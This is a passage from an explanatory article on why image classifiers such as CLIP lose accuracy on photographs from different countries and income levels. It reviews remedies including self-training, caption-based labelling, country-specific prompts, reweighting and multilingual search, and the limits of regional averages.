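Here *x* is a photograph, *y* its category, *b* the background and *f* the object in the foreground. The three factors stand for context (which backgrounds are likely for a category), the design of the object and how common the category is. The formula relies on the simplifying assumption that background and design are independent within a category. In reality, a charcoal stove, for example, is more likely than a gas cooker to stand in a yard.

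Balancing the number of photographs per category reduced the drop in accuracy by about a fifth for objects and by more than a third for scenes, from 20.1 points to 12.9. Class frequency therefore matters, but less than Ostyakov and Nikolenko found in their competition. Of the remaining differences, context seems to matter more for animals, and design more for equipment such as brooms and sewing machines. Food had the smallest drop in accuracy.

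This division also suggests why the eight methods failed. Researchers had developed them mainly for changes that affect every category similarly, such as from photographs to drawings, whereas differences between countries affect only some categories. If one set has many monasteries and the other many baseball stadiums, making the two sets look alike overall could match the wrong scenes.

A later contest on GeoNet had a similar outcome. Sheng, Wang and Liang (2023), in *Self-training solutions for the ICCV 2023 GeoNet Challenge*, used a network to label the Asian photographs and then trained it on those predicted labels. This raised top-3 accuracy for objects on the contest's test set from 63.3% to 64.5%. The organisers' baseline was 49.7%, so most of the team's advantage came from a better network and better training on American photographs.

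Using the text that accompanies photographs has helped much more. In *Tell, Don't Show!*, Kalluri, Majumder and Chandraker (2024) trained a text classifier to predict the category of American photographs from their captions and tags. They then applied it to the Asian photographs' text and trained an image classifier on the labels it predicted. Accuracy on Asian photographs rose from 52.5% to 63.7% for objects and from 44.9% to 56.1% for scenes. Once trained, the image classifier needs no text. Some of the older methods also helped with the stronger network used in this study, but the best of them reached only 56.8% for objects.

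The method works because words differ less between places than pictures do. A Flickr user in Seoul may tag a photograph "candle" even if the candle looks unlike any in the American training set. But GeoNet also suits the method unusually well, because its makers used search terms and tags to collect and sort many of the photographs. The gain may be smaller for photographs with vague captions, and the method doesn't help with things that nobody photographs and describes online.

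### Describing objects in words

CLIP's usual text for a category is a phrase such as "a photo of a stove". Buettner and colleagues added a country to this text ("a photo of a stove in Burundi"), along with descriptions of how each object looks in that country, written by the language model GPT-3. This requires no new photographs and no training, but the user has to know where each picture was taken. Accuracy rose more for Africa than for Europe, as the table at the start shows, and fell by 0.4 points for the Americas.

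They also trained CLIP on 16 European photographs per category. Training of this kind replaces "a photo of a" with a few lists of numbers that the model learns. To stop these from fitting Europe too closely, the researchers minimised:

total loss = label loss + *λ* × (1 − average cos(*w*<sub>*c*</sub>, *k*<sub>*c*</sub>))

The label loss is high when the model gives the right label a low probability. For each category *c*, *w* is CLIP's numerical representation of the learned text, and *k* is the average representation of the descriptions for 49 countries outside Europe. The cosine between *w* and *k* is 1 when they point in the same direction, so the second term penalises the model when its *w* for "stove", for example, points in a different direction from *k*. The constant *λ* sets the size of the penalty.

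Outside Europe, this method did better than training on 12 local photographs per category, or 1,140 in total. But those photographs would cost only about $1,200 at GeoDE's price, so the method saves little money. Compared with ordinary training of the same kind, it raised accuracy by 2.5 points for low-income homes and 2.1 points for high-income ones, narrowing the gap between them by only 0.4 points.

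A more recent approach describes what an object is for. Nwatu and colleagues found that describing only the function narrowed the income gap but lowered overall retrieval. They also tried combining the function with the object's name, as in "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils". CLIP's score for how well text and picture match rose with income when the text was only the name, but hardly varied with income when the text included both. Compared with names alone, the combined text helped CLIP find clearly more of the right photographs from poorer homes, but slightly fewer from richer ones.

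### Choosing differently from the web

Another way to avoid paying for photographs is to select existing ones more evenly, or to give those from under-represented places more weight in training. GeoYFCC, drawn from the Flickr collection YFCC100M, covers 62 countries, most of them in Europe according to Ramaswamy and colleagues. Its labels are unchecked tags, and 20 of the 1,197 tags account for 34% of the dataset. GeoYFCC's makers also proposed a third approach, which adapts a classifier using a numerical summary of pictures from the place where it will be used.

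Reweighting takes almost no extra work, but it can't add what the existing pictures lack, such as a kind of stove that nobody has posted. If a country has 50 pictures of kitchens, counting each one twenty times still shows the network only those 50. Reweighting can also strengthen an outsider's view of a country. Basu and colleagues cite a finding that web pictures from African countries often reflect Western perspectives instead of local ones.

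Searching in more languages can bring in new pictures. Kalluri and colleagues obtained about 190,000 Flickr photographs located in the United States from the Places collection, but only 27,000 located in Asia. They translated the collection's 205 scene names into Hindi, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew, searched Flickr again with both the English and translated names, and found about 190,000 more photographs from Asia. They don't report how many of these came from the translated names.

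Training on multilingual web data has raised accuracy more than it has narrowed gaps between groups. *SigLIP 2* reports 55.2% accuracy on Dollar Street, up from 52.1% for the previous SigLIP at the same size and resolution, but the accuracy gap between richer and poorer households shrank only slightly.

### What regional averages hide

One objection to these remedies is that a region is a poor substitute for a culture. GeoDE's "Africa" is mostly Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, and GeoNet treats Asia as one place, although its makers acknowledge that Asia varies more than the United States. Averages over such large areas can hide opposite changes. With one version of CLIP, Buettner and colleagues' training method lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in North America and raised it by 0.8 in Central and South America, so the average for the Americas barely changed.

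Conditions also vary within countries. GeoDE doesn't record household income, so a model could score equally well in all six regions and still fail on photographs from the poorest homes in each. Country descriptions can miss this variation too. GPT-3's descriptions included mud mostly for homes in Africa, which may help CLIP recognise a village house but is unlikely to help it recognise a flat in Lagos. Buettner and colleagues warn that such descriptions can be wrong, biased or exaggerated.

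Most of these remedies also keep a list of categories that began in English, and translating the names doesn't add new concepts. To compare the same categories in both places, Kalluri and colleagues kept only the 600 of 5,000 ImageNet concepts that had at least 20 photographs from each place, which excluded things found only in Asia. Removing insulting categories for people doesn't address this problem. MaRVL addresses it directly by using concepts supplied by native speakers.

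Nwatu and colleagues checked the category lists of seven datasets for the 100 objects that appeared least often in their relabelled version of Dollar Street, such as the calabash and the earthen pot. Open Images, with almost 20,000 categories, included 61 of them. ImageNet-1K included 8, and GeoDE, with 40 broad categories, included none. Thirty-four were missing from all seven lists, though the researchers caution that some may appear there under a synonym.
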